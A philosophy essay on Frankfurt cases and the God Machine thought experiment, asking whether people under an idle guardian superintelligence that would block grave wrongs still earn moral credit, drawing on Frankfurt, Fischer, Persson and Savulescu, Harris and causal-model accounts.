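# Frankfurt cases and a guardian superintelligence: does moral credit survive when wrongdoing is impossible?

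## Frankfurt's case and the guardian that would make it real

A Frankfurt case is a story in which a person acts on their own, but someone else would have made them do the same thing if they had been about to do otherwise. Philosophers use these cases to test whether people deserve blame or praise only if they could have done otherwise. The cases are named after the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued against that requirement in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He wrote that practically no one at the time questioned it.

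For some forty years, philosophers used the hidden figure in these stories only to test principles. In 2012, two philosophers who work on the ethics of human enhancement described a computer that would watch everyone on Earth, much as Frankfurt's villain watched one man, and would prevent the gravest crimes. Such a machine would give the puzzle a practical side, because if nobody could commit murder, it is unclear whether anybody would still deserve credit for refraining from it.

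### The principle and the story against it

The principle of alternate possibilities, as Frankfurt named it, holds that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Everyday excuses seem to rest on it. For example, nobody blames a bystander for failing to pull a child out of a river if the bystander was chained to a railing. The principle is also a premise in an old argument about determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, human choices included. If determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, and responsibility requires that ability, then nobody is responsible for anything. Many philosophers who disliked this conclusion argued about what "could have done otherwise" means, but Frankfurt rejected the principle itself.

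Frankfurt starts by distinguishing two effects of hypnosis. It makes a man act, and it leaves him no alternative. These effects occur together so often that people treat them as one, but some circumstances could leave a man no alternative without helping to cause what he does.

Frankfurt works towards such circumstances through three men, all called Jones. Each decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then demands that he do that very thing, threatening a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in, and he does it. The first Jones is so stubborn that no threat would have moved him. He is responsible, but he also had alternatives, so he is not a counterexample to the principle. The second panics, forgets what he had decided and acts out of terror. Frankfurt does not hold him responsible for the act, though perhaps for the earlier decision. The third would have given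 in to the threat if he had not already decided to act, but he acts solely on that decision. Frankfurt thinks the threat does not reduce his responsibility. He admits, however, that defenders of the principle can reply that this Jones still had an alternative, though an awful one, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

To get round the reply Frankfurt brings in a man called Black.

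1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and he would rather not show his hand.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and watches for an indication of which way he will go. In a footnote Frankfurt supplies one: Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Later writers call such an indication a prior sign.
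3. If the sign points the wrong way, Black steps in and makes sure that Jones decides on the action and performs it. He might use a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct interference with Jones's brain. Frankfurt leaves the method open on purpose, so that anyone with a theory of "could have done otherwise" can pick whatever would, on that theory, shut every other door.
4. Black never has to do anything. Jones decides on the action for reasons of his own and carries it out.

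Philosophers now call Black a counterfactual intervener, because he stands ready to intervene but never has to. Jones could not have done otherwise, since Black would have prevented it. Yet Jones seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. So a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise, and the principle is false. Frankfurt applies this to good deeds too. He writes that it would be unreasonable to withhold the praise Jones's action would normally earn him, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in leading Jones to act.

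Frankfurt proposes replacing the old principle with a weaker one, under which people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This still excuses the chained bystander, provided he wanted to help, but not Jones.

Frankfurt grants that something is still up to Jones, namely whether he acts on his own or through Black's intervention, and critics have relied heavily on this concession. He also remarks in a footnote that anyone who objects to a human manipulator may replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same job.

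### The God Machine

The machine comes from a debate about moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve people's motives. The philosopher John Harris had objected that such enhancement would take away people's "freedom to fall", a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man able to stand yet free to fall. Savulescu and Persson (2012) replied in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* that a person with more sympathy or a stronger sense of justice is no less free than anyone else. They then imagined a device that would take away the freedom to fall, to see how bad that would be.

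Savulescu and Persson (2018), in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, the Greek edition of the paper, set the story in 2050. Genetically modified neurons transmit data on their activity to a worldwide network of computers trillions of times smarter and faster than the best of the early 2000s. The most powerful, the God Machine, can teach and develop itself. It monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can alter them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing. When someone intends to commit murder and the act has become inevitable, the machine intervenes and the would-be murderer "changes his mind". He never learns of the intervention and attributes his revulsion at killing an innocent person to his moral education.

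The machine leaves small lies and infidelities alone. People in the story argue over whether it should also stop adultery or cheating in exams, but the settled rule is that it stops only acts that would have led to prison, and the prisons then close. By 2050 the machine seldom intervenes, because moral enhancement has made people so much better that they hardly ever choose a serious wrong.

Four years later, Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, restated the idea and explicitly linked it to Frankfurt. They first describe a "freaky mechanism" in one person's brain that would have forced the right decision if that person had been in the process of making a wrong one, but that never has to operate. The God Machine extends the idea to all of humanity. It prevents murder, torture and rape but not petty larceny, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself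 and can be justified only by preventing something worse. They also distinguish the machine from criminal law. A law against murder takes away the freedom to murder, but people can still break it and face punishment, whereas the machine also takes away the ability.

No such machine exists. Persson and Savulescu doubt that one is likely in the foreseeable future, "if ever", and use the idea to ask whether anything could justify the horror most people feel at it. The thought experiment has since entered discussions of artificial intelligence. *The God Machine* (Pastwa 2025) puts it at the centre of a study of "post-religious communication" and treats AI as a dimension of technological transcendence. Persson and Savulescu's self-developing computer, trillions of times smarter than its predecessors, was already very close to what people now call a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence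 far more capable than any human being.

### The guardian and its three designs

A guardian is a superintelligence that watches people and would step in only if they were about to choose or do something seriously wrong. The God Machine is the best-known example. The definition leaves open at what point the guardian steps in, which matters a good deal. There are three main possibilities.

- **Design A** stops a bad decision before it forms.
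- **Design B** lets the decision form and reverses it just afterwards.
- **Design C** leaves the decision alone and blocks the act or its harm.

Suppose Oskar has lost a job to a rival and is tempted to poison him. Under design A, he can hate the rival, imagine the funeral, read about poisons and lean more and more towards using one, but he cannot decide to do it. When he is about to decide on murder, the guardian steers him to a different decision.

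Design B gives Oskar a little more, because he can decide to poison the rival. But the decision lasts only a moment and is gone before he can plan the murder, buy anything for it or act on it in any other way. Either it seems to him that he has changed his mind, or he forgets the decision entirely.

With a guardian of design C, Oskar can decide on Monday to poison his rival, stay decided all week and buy the poison. Depending on how late the guardian acts, either his hand freezes over the rival's tea, or he stirs in the poison and the rival drinks it unharmed. Oskar can attempt murder but cannot succeed, and people would readily blame him for the attempt.

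The harder case for the theory is one in which the guardian does not have to intervene. Suppose that Oskar, just as tempted, thinks of what the death would do to the rival and his family, and gives up the idea on his own. What happens in Oskar's head and in the world is then the same under all three designs, which differ only in what he could have done instead. Under A he could not even have decided to poison the rival, under B he could have decided to for an instant, and under C he could have attempted it. So anyone who thinks that credit depends on the alternatives will think it matters which guardian Oskar lives under.

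The literature does not always distinguish the designs. Black and the freaky mechanism belong to design A, since both would act while the person is still deciding. The God Machine of 2012 waits until the intention has formed, which is design B. Yet Savulescu and Persson add in a note that people under the machine remain free to *choose* to fall but cannot turn the choice into a deed, which fits design C better. In the 2016 version, the machine acts when someone is about to decide or immediately after the decision, so it could be A or B.

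Design C is the least exotic, and crude forms of it already exist. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, a 2013 reply to the God Machine paper, Sparrow mentions a sedative gas that stops someone in the middle of an assault. He remarks that hardly anyone would call this a moral improvement in the attacker. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* similarly notes that a person subject to interventions that restrict only what they can do might keep every immoral motive and be unable to act on it.

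### How the guardian differs from Black

The guardian differs from Black in at least four respects, any of which might keep Frankfurt's verdict on Jones from applying to Oskar. Even if Black does not reduce Jones's responsibility, a guardian that stays idle might still reduce Oskar's.

A guardian would cover everyone for life, whereas Black watches one man on one occasion. Jones grew up and learned right from wrong without Black's influence. People under a guardian would form their characters in a world where nobody they know has ever committed murder. Harris objected that the machine would keep people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that it prevents only the gravest wrongs, and that people could still learn from petty larceny and tax evasion. That is a fair reply about learning in general, but it is less clear that tax evasion teaches what a person needs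 to know about killing. The 2012 paper does consider an arrangement in which children grow up connected to the machine and choose as adults whether to stay connected. As Savulescu and Persson concede, criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so a guardian that really ruled out serious crime would have to cover some people against their will.

**People know about the guardian.** Black stays hidden, so Jones deliberates as he would have anyway. In the God Machine story, people know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. Some care so much about their freedom that they take extra courses in moral improvement to rid themselves of any intention the machine would have to alter. A man who recoils from a murderous thought cannot tell whether the recoil was his own. Frankfurt does hold Jones responsible in a case where he knows about a threat but acts on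 his earlier decision, though that Jones knows about only one threat on one occasion.

**The guardian rules out grave wrongs and leaves the rest open.** Black wants Jones to perform one particular action, so that is the only thing Jones can end up doing. The guardian requires no particular action from Oskar, who can avoid his rival, sue him, insult him, steal his umbrella or make friends with him. So most good conduct under a guardian is as avoidable as it ever was. A woman who returns a lost wallet could have kept it, since the guardian ignores petty theft, and a man who gives a kidney to a stranger could have refused. Frankfurt's puzzle arises only for abstaining from grave wrongs. Some grave wrongs, however, consist in doing nothing, such as watching a child drown in shallow water. A guardian that also prevented these would have to make people perform a rescue, and on those occasions it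 would be very like Black. Persson and Savulescu's examples of murder, torture and rape don't raise this problem, because they are all things that people do.

**The guardian may err.** Frankfurt stipulates that Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide. An actual guardian would need some way of knowing what people will decide, which might not be available in time. It might miss a murder, in which case the wrong was possible after all, and someone who abstained on a similar occasion may have had more of an alternative than anyone supposed. Or it might step in on someone who was going to do the right thing anyway, and so take over a good decision that would have been the person's own. Persson and Savulescu allow that the God Machine might malfunction and wreak havoc on human lives. They suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts it stops, though the assembly could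 not change a few prohibitions, such as the one on killing innocent people. This review would not make the machine's predictions more accurate.

### What is in question, and who disagrees

Discussions of the guardian often fail to distinguish several things that a person might lose. The most basic is responsibility, which a person has when a deed is their own in the way that opens them to praise or blame. Moral credit requires more, because it means being rightly praised for a good act as one's own doing. If Oskar gives up the poisoning because the rival has cancelled tea, he may well be responsible for giving it up, but there is nothing to praise. Moral worth is the value a right act has because of the motives it was done from, beyond its being right. If two men leave the poison in the cupboard, one because he is afraid of being found out and the other because he sees that the rival's life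 is not his to take, only the second man's restraint has moral worth. Virtue is a person's stable disposition to see, feel and do what is good for the right reasons, so one fine refusal does not prove it.

A guardian might leave Oskar's responsibility for one refusal unchanged and yet, over thirty years, make it harder for him to become a good man. People rarely praise one another for not committing murder, since most have never come close to it. If anyone deserves credit for abstaining, it is someone like Oskar who was seriously tempted. For everyone else, the more natural question is about virtue.

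There are four main positions on whether credit survives. Frankfurt, and Persson and Savulescu after him, hold that **an idle guardian takes nothing from moral credit**, because only what actually led to the decision counts. Others hold that **credit needs an alternative**, but disagree about whether the guardian leaves one. Harris is broadly in this group. He has claimed that virtue requires the freedom to fall, and in *Moral Blindness* he insists that being good means choosing, on evidence and argument, not to do wrong, rather than just happening to do no evil. A third view is that **praise needs no alternative although blame does**, so people under a guardian could still earn praise. The fourth is that **being in the guardian's power undermines responsibility**, however rarely the guardian uses that power. Sparrow bases this view on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of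 domination, where domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will. In Pettit's example, a slave is still a slave even if his kindly master never interferes with him.

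## The view that an idle guardian takes nothing from moral credit

On this view, credit depends on what actually led a person to act. A guardian that never steps in does not lead anyone to do anything, so it cannot reduce the credit they earn. Harris took the opposing position when he wrote against moral enhancement, "There is no virtue in doing what you must," which Diéguez and Véliz quote in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* They list several replies to him, all of which reject the principle of alternate possibilities, as Frankfurt did. Defenders of the idle guardian think that "must" confuses being forced to act with merely being unable to act otherwise.

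### Why an idle fact cannot excuse

Frankfurt supports the intuition that Jones is responsible with an argument. If someone had no alternative, but this is not why they acted, then whatever closed off the alternatives could be removed from the story without changing what the person did or why. He concludes that it would be "quite gratuitous" to give the lack of alternatives any weight in judging the person. Oskar gives up the poisoning because he thinks of what the death would do to his rival's family. Without the guardian, he would have had the same thought and made the same decision.

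The argument also explains why "I couldn't have done otherwise" is usually a good excuse. Frankfurt thinks people accept it because they assume the lack of an alternative explains the act. If a man skips his sister's wedding because he can't be bothered to go, and later learns that no trains were running that day, it would be disingenuous for him to blame the trains. Similarly, if a woman sits up all night with a sick friend and learns in the morning that a flood would have kept her from leaving, the friend has no reason to thank her less.

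John Martin Fischer, who has done much to develop this reasoning, calls it the Irrelevance Principle in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (2012). On this principle, if a fact does not help to explain why someone acted as they did, it is irrelevant to whether they are morally responsible at all, meaning responsible to some degree for something. Fischer limits the principle this way because he thinks it has counterexamples if it also covers how responsible a person is, or exactly what for. Frankfurt had claimed more, that Jones bears *precisely the same* responsibility as he would have without Black. So Fischer's principle supports the claim that Oskar is responsible for something, but does not by itself support the claim that he deserves full praise for his restraint.

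Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) reports another objection, from the philosopher Carl Ginet. A man believes that he can stop the rain whenever he likes by saying a certain prayer. He doesn't bother, and it goes on raining. He could not have stopped it, but that is not why he failed to, since he would have stayed silent even if the prayer worked. By Frankfurt's reasoning, his inability seems irrelevant, and he is absurdly held responsible for failing to stop the rain. Fischer answers that the laws of nature, as things actually went, guaranteed that no prayer would stop it. The man also differs from Oskar in a simpler way, because his silence contributed nothing to the rain, whereas Oskar's decision produced his restraint. So the view requires both that the guardian stay idle and that the person's own choice bring about the act.

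Fischer compares two people. A neurologist manipulates the first person's brain to produce all of their desires and decisions, but only stands ready to do the same to the second. Neither could have done otherwise, but only the first is a marionette. Of the second, Fischer writes that "you can be in charge without being in control."

People who disagree about determinism can agree that an idle guardian takes nothing from moral credit. Libertarians think that free choice exists and that determinism would rule it out. Fischer imagines that Jones's choice has no determining cause and comes about exactly as a libertarian would require, while Black stands ready as before. He thinks that even a libertarian can then hold Jones responsible, though Jones had no alternative. In his 2012 paper, Fischer separates the factors that bring an act about from the factors that make it inevitable. If determinism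 is true, these are arguably the same. With an idle guardian they are different, since Oskar's thoughts bring about his restraint and the guardian makes it inevitable. Someone could therefore believe that determinism would destroy all credit and still hold that an idle guardian does not.

### The freaky mechanism

Persson and Savulescu apply Frankfurt's reasoning to praise. They compare the owner of the "freaky mechanism" with someone without one who makes the right decision for exactly the same reasons. Nobody doubts that the second person deserves praise. They argue that what matters is what actually led to the decision, not what could have led to it but didn't.

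This comparison goes further than Fischer's restricted principle because it concerns how much praise a person deserves. Suppose a man called Emil lives beyond the guardian's reach and goes through exactly what Oskar goes through, from the lost job to the change of heart. Anyone who praises Emil more than Oskar has to explain the difference by something that never happened to either of them. A critic can reply that the two men differ in what they are able to do, which is a fact about them as they actually are. The comparison does not refute that reply, but the critic still has to explain why an ability Emil never used makes his restraint more admirable.

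Persson and Savulescu do not count the mechanism as moral enhancement, because it does not strengthen the person's motives. This helps their case, because if a drug had made Oskar kinder, someone might give the drug part of the credit. An idle mechanism contributes nothing to the decision, so there is no reason to give it any credit.

### The locked room

Harris replied that the mechanism is like a locked door, and wrote that if you are in a room and do not know that it is locked, you are certainly not free to leave. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, traces all such cases back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who described a man staying willingly in a room without knowing that he was locked in.

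Persson and Savulescu agree that you are not free to leave a locked room but deny that this makes your staying unfree. If you wrongly believe that you could leave and decide to stay, your deliberation may be the same as if the door were open. They conclude that you freely decide to stay and freely stay. Their argument at this stage relies on your not knowing that the door is locked, but people who know about their guardian would not be ignorant in this way.

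They then change the example so that, instead of having a false belief, you don't know whether the door is locked. You could get up and check, but you don't, because you want to stay either way. Since you could have checked, you freely refrained from checking. They say it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on a lock you freely chose not to check.

That last step is open to doubt. What a person has done often depends on facts they chose not to find out. Even if a host freely decides not to look at the label on the wine, whether he poisons his guests depends on what is in it. Persson and Savulescu could answer that freedom depends on how someone came to act, not on what the act turned out to be. This is plausible, but it is very close to the claim Harris denies, so he has little reason to concede it.

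The locked room also differs from the freaky mechanism in a way that favours Harris. A person in the room can still decide to leave and try the handle, whereas the mechanism would prevent the decision itself. A guardian of design C is roughly like the room, since it leaves the decision alone and blocks only the deed. A critic could therefore agree that the man in the room stays freely, because he could have tried to go, and still deny that the person with the mechanism decides freely.

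### Does the view break "ought implies can"?

Philosophers widely accept that if someone ought to do something, they must be able to do it. Harris claimed that Persson and Savulescu's view would definitively refute this principle. They reply that it would do so only if they held that you ought to leave the room although you cannot. They hold instead that you may be obliged to *stay*, which you can do, even though you cannot leave. This fits a guardian well. Oskar ought to leave his rival alive, and he can, since the guardian blocks only what he ought not to do.

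Harris also offered an argument, which Persson and Savulescu had to rearrange before it was valid:

1. "Ought implies can" implies indeterminism, the view that determinism is false.
2. Indeterminism implies the principle of alternate possibilities.
3. So "ought implies can" implies the principle of alternate possibilities.

If this is right, anyone who gives up the principle of alternate possibilities must also give up "ought implies can". Persson and Savulescu object mainly to the argument's first premise. Harris had written that some version of compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true, is probably right. A compatibilist can take "can do otherwise" to mean that the person *would* do otherwise if they decided to. On that reading, determinism does not prevent people from being able to do what they ought to do, so the first premise is false.

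The second premise also looks weak. In Fischer's 1982 example, Jones's choice has no determining cause, so determinism is false, yet he seems responsible without having had an alternative. If he is responsible, the falsity of determinism does not establish the principle of alternate possibilities. Harris would deny that Jones is responsible, but he would need a different argument for that.

Persson and Savulescu think the disagreement depends on whether an obligation to do something requires a *dual* power, both to do it and to refrain. "Ought implies can", as most people understand it, requires only the power to do it. Their answer is convincing for right acts, which are what moral credit concerns. Extending it to blame would take more work, because to say that Jones ought not to have done something wrong is to say that he ought to have refrained, and Black made sure that he couldn't.

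### Guidance control

Frankfurt's replacement principle gives a condition under which people are not responsible, but it does not explain what makes them responsible. The best-known account of that is Fischer and the philosopher Mark Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which is acting from one's own capacity to respond to reasons, whether or not one could have done otherwise. Fischer contrasts it with regulative control, which includes the freedom to do otherwise. Most people have both kinds most of the time. Fischer thinks the principle of alternate possibilities seems so obvious because people notice their regulative control and wrongly assume that responsibility depends on it. When Oskar gives up the poisoning, he has guidance control but not regulative control.

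Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book that first appeared in 1998, begin with a rough version. A person has guidance control of an act if it comes from the person's own "weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". In its final form the theory requires *moderate* responsiveness. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation or, in other cases, hypnosis. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what moderate responsiveness requires. Together with ownership, it gives three conditions:

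- **Ownership.** The mechanism is the person's own. Roughly, the person has come to see themselves as the agent of what it produces.
- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the person recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
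- **Weak reactivity.** There is at least one such situation in which the person not only recognises the reason but does otherwise *because* of it.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a $50 ticket for the Los Angeles Philharmonic. The buyer would presumably have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if the same buyer would not have seen that $6 million was also too much, the pattern would make no sense, and the buyer would not be responsible for the purchase. Reactivity requires only one situation in which the mechanism would react to a reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them. Many commentators have rejected that claim, and Fischer has since argued that the theory can survive without it.

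The theory applies to an idle guardian because each test keeps the same kind of mechanism in place. If the guardian stepped in, Oskar's decision would come from its steering, not his own deliberation. Those cases therefore can't show how responsive his deliberation is. The test is what Oskar would do if he finished deliberating without the guardian's involvement, a step that the philosopher Neil Levy has challenged.

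Suppose the rival were about to poison the town's water supply and that killing him was the only way to stop it. If Oskar would see this as a sufficient reason to kill him, and would act on it, his deliberation passes. A guardian is less restrictive than Black in this case. Black would make Jones do what Black wanted even if Jones had an excellent reason to do something else. A guardian steps in only against serious wrongs, so if killing the rival were right, a guardian with good judgement would let Oskar do it. Even while the guardian is running, Oskar can respond to good moral reasons for acting otherwise, and the only thing he cannot do is commit a serious wrong for bad reasons.

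Todd and Tognazzini themselves wanted to show that Fischer and Ravizza's theory counts too many people as responsible. In their example, Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see that this person's pain is. If his pattern of recognition counts as understandable, Fischer and Ravizza have to hold him responsible for the slap, though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If it does not, they have to excuse him even when he slaps people whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini would keep the theory but require that a person be able to recognise the reason that actually applies.

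This is not much of a problem for Oskar, who gives up the poisoning because he sees what is wrong with it. But the same gap appears if he is blind to his rival's interests and gives up the plan only because poison is expensive. His deliberation could still pass the tests, and he could be responsible for his restraint without deserving praise for it. So if Oskar had guidance control, the restraint was his own, but whether it was admirable depends on his reason.

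### The causal structure in symbols

It can seem doubtful that Oskar's choice produced his restraint, because the restraint would have happened whatever he chose. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, thinks this difficulty disappears once the case is written as a causal model, a set of variables with equations showing how some depend on others. He is surprised that almost none of the enormous literature on Frankfurt cases uses causal models.

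Let each variable be 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. (The letters have nothing to do with the three designs of guardian.)

- *C*: the person makes the right choice on their own.
- *G*: the guardian intervenes.
- *A*: the right act occurs.

The guardian intervenes exactly when the person fails to choose rightly, and either one is enough for the right act:

*G* = not-*C*

*A* = *C* or *G*

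In Oskar's case *C* = 1, so *G* = 0 and *A* = 1. By the simplest test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. If *C* is set to 0, *G* becomes 1 and *A* is still 1. So *A* does not depend on *C*, and by this test Oskar's choice did not cause his restraint. The guardian did not cause it either, because it did nothing. By this test the restraint has no cause, so the test must be flawed.

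The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better test, which allows other variables to be held at their actual values while the suspected cause is changed. If we hold *G* at 0, because the guardian did not intervene, and set *C* to 0, then *A* = 0. The right act depends on the choice when the backup stays idle, so *C* caused *A*. Enno Fischer (not the Fischer of guidance control) calls a factor of this kind a path-changing actual cause in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (2021). The guardian's readiness fails the test, because with *C* at 1, *A* is 1 whatever value *G* has.

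Beckers prefers to define a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. *C* = 1 meets this definition because it is sufficient for *A* = 1 by itself, and removing it leaves the set empty. He also requires an alternative to the cause that would not have produced the effect by the same route. *C* = 0 is such an alternative, because it would have led to *A* = 1 only through *G*, whereas *C* = 1 leads to it directly.

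Beckers takes his example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In this Frankfurt case, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The poisoning caused the death on every definition of causation that Beckers considers for the case. He classes the example as a standard case of early preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and thereby prevents a backup cause from starting. In late preemption, the backup is already under way when the effect happens. For example, two assassins shoot at a victim, and the faster bullet makes the victim collapse out of the path of the slower one. An idle guardian, like Black, is a backup that has not started to act.

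Beckers adds a condition about what the person believed, because causing something is not enough to make a person responsible for it. A person can meet this condition by believing that acting differently would have made the outcome less likely, as Oskar does if he has never heard of the guardian. If he is certain that the guardian would stop him, he can still meet it by believing that his choice decides whether *he* is the cause. Beckers included this second way for cases like a firing squad, in which each member knows that the victim will die whether or not they shoot.

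The model establishes that the fact that an outcome would have happened anyway is no reason to deny that Oskar brought it about. It does not settle whether he deserves credit. Beckers takes responsibility to be weaker than praise, and he assumes that the agent controls the action that the model starts from. A critic could therefore accept every step of the calculation and still think that *C* was never fully Oskar's own choice, because the guardian would have prevented the opposite one.

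### What the view concedes

Defenders of this view accept that people under a guardian lose some freedom. Persson and Savulescu say that the owner of the freaky mechanism is not free to decide to act immorally, and that under the God Machine people would lose even the ability to commit the gravest wrongs. They claim only that credit does not depend on that freedom, so they cannot and do not say that Oskar is as free as Emil.

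Defenders of this view also have to accept that if the guardian stops someone, that person earns no credit for what follows. Fischer thinks it is obvious that Jones would not have been responsible if Black's computer had intervened, since the decision would not have been his own in the right sense. In the model, this is the case where *C* = 0, *G* = 1 and *A* = 1, and the guardian causes the right act. On a cruder version of the sufficient-set definition, the person's failure to choose rightly would also count as a cause, because it set off the guardian. Beckers finds the same absurd result in a case where an assassin holds his fire and so lets another assassin's bullet kill the victim. His requirement about routes removes the result in both cases.

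The would-be murderer in the God Machine story is therefore wrong to credit his moral education for his change of mind. The machine caused it, so he deserves no praise, however sincere his revulsion feels to him.

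## The view that credit needs an alternative, and whether the guardian leaves one

The case for the idle guardian requires rejecting the principle of alternate possibilities. Many philosophers keep the principle, but they disagree about whether Oskar deserves credit for giving up the poisoning. On the strict view he doesn't, because the guardian has taken away his alternative. Defenders of the flicker of freedom reply that he still had a small alternative, since he could have made the guardian step in, and that this is enough for credit.

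### What should he have done instead?

In one version of Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black, Jones decides to break a promise, and a neuroscientist would have compelled that decision if Jones had not reached it on his own. In 2000 David Widerker asked Frankfurt about Jones, "what, in your opinion, should he have done instead?" Frankfurt cannot answer that Jones should not have decided to break the promise, because that was not in Jones's power. So Widerker does not see how Frankfurt can blame Jones for the decision. He calls this the What-should-he-have-done defence, or W-defence. *The W-Defense Defended* (Capes 2024) quotes Widerker's question and defends his argument.

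Capes turns the question into an argument:

1. A person is blameworthy for what they did only if it would have been reasonable to expect them not to do it.
2. If they could not have avoided doing it, it would not have been reasonable to expect them not to do it.
3. So a person who could not have avoided what they did is not blameworthy for it.

The standard is what a morally competent judge who knew all the relevant facts could reasonably expect. Such a judge knows about the neuroscientist, even though Jones does not.

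The first premise explains a wide range of ordinary excuses. People don't blame small children, or adults who act in blameless ignorance, even when they could have done otherwise, because nobody could reasonably have expected better of them. To support the second premise, Capes imagines Sandy and George on a beach, watching a child drown. Sandy can swim out, but George is recovering from open-heart surgery and can't. It is reasonable to expect a rescue from Sandy but not from George, and the obvious reason is that he can't attempt one. If he miraculously got his strength back, and knew it, people could expect as much of him as of her.

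Frankfurt replied in 2003 that Jones is blameworthy even though nobody could reasonably have expected him to avoid the decision, because the neuroscientist played no part in leading him to it. Michael McKenna, who sides with Frankfurt, points Widerker to what Jones did do, which was to break a promise for selfish reasons, knowing it was wrong. But McKenna admits that Widerker has identified a real intuition in favour of requiring alternatives. According to Capes, people's judgement of Jones depends on which part of the story they attend to.

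The W-defence is harder to apply to a guardian than to Black, because Black makes a wrong act unavoidable, whereas a guardian prevents wrong acts. Suppose that under design C Oskar stirs in the poison and his rival drinks it unharmed. If someone asks what Oskar should have done instead, we can answer that he should have left the poison in the cupboard, which he was free to do. So the W-defence excuses nobody who does wrong under a guardian that works as intended. If Oskar gives up the plan, there is nothing he should have done instead. Widerker's argument concerns blame, and it threatens Oskar's credit only if something similar is true of praise.

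### Whether the argument extends to praise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), sets out several arguments for the principle, some of which cover praise. The simplest is that it is unfair to praise or blame people for what they could not avoid. For instance, people are less inclined to admire the generosity of someone who gives compulsively. But anyone who doubts that praise requires an alternative will also doubt that *fair* praise does, so the appeal to fairness is unlikely to persuade them. The compulsive giver also differs importantly from Oskar, because the compulsion causes the gifts, while the guardian did not cause Oskar's restraint.

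A closer parallel to Widerker's question is what Oskar could have done that was *worse*. Emil, who lives beyond the guardian's reach, could have killed his rival. If Oskar could not, a defender of the strict view can say that praising him is like praising a man for staying sober in a town without alcohol. But the man in the dry town may never have had to resist anything, while Oskar was tempted, believed he could act on the temptation, and talked himself out of it. He is more like a drinker who pours away what he thinks is whisky, not knowing that a friend has replaced it with cold tea. The drinker has done something difficult, and the friend's precaution did not make it easier.

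A more radical argument makes alternatives a condition of acting at all. Waking at a noise, stumbling and blushing are things that happen to people, and one explanation is that people have no power to avoid them. Some philosophers therefore hold that an event counts as a person's action only if the person could have avoided it. If they are right, and if design A left Oskar no alternative, his giving up the poisoning would not even be something he did. This view is hard to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an addict who takes a drug because of an irresistible urge still seems to be doing something. The view also implies that if determinism is true, nobody has ever acted. And Oskar, unlike someone who blushes, weighed reasons and reached a conclusion because of them.

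### Harris on making a difference

Harris's objection to moral enhancement rests on freedom and does not depend on blame. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) wrote that the space between knowing the good and doing it is "entirely inhabited by freedom". On his reading of Milton, God could have made people unable to fall, but only by taking away their freedom. Harris prefers measures that leave immoral acts possible and give people moral, legal and prudential reasons not to commit them.

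In *Moral Blindness*, his later reply to Persson and Savulescu, Harris argues that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. He describes a traveller who is proud of his passport and reassured by it, unaware that the authorities have secretly cancelled it. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that the traveller suffers no harm as long as he never reaches a border. In another example, seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the God Machine replaces the drugs with sugar pills. Even if they all die without reaching for the pills, they have lost control over the time and manner of their deaths.

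These examples are persuasive about freedom, but Persson and Savulescu deny only that credit depends on freedom. The traveller with the cancelled passport might spend the year at home nursing his father. He has lost the freedom to go abroad, yet his father seems to owe him just as much thanks as if he could have gone.

To show that responsibility is lost too, Harris needs a further claim, which the bioethicist Jonathan Pugh identifies in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*. Harris holds that to be an agent is to be capable of action, and that without this capacity decision-making is "morally and practically barren". Pugh takes him to mean that responsibility requires free choices that can make a robust difference to the world. Pugh calls this *counterfactual external-state responsibility*, because it depends on what would have happened outside the person's head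 if they had chosen differently. Under the God Machine, the right thing happens whether or not people choose it, so on this view even those who never intend any harm lose their responsibility.

The rival will be alive next week whatever Oskar decides, so on this view Oskar is not responsible for the rival's survival. Since credit presupposes responsibility, anyone who accepts this will find it hard to give Oskar full moral credit. Harris has been reluctant to draw that conclusion. When Persson and Savulescu read him as saying that people without the freedom to fall deserve no praise, he answered, "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." Pugh makes Harris's remarks consistent by reading them in light of Aristotle's account of virtue.

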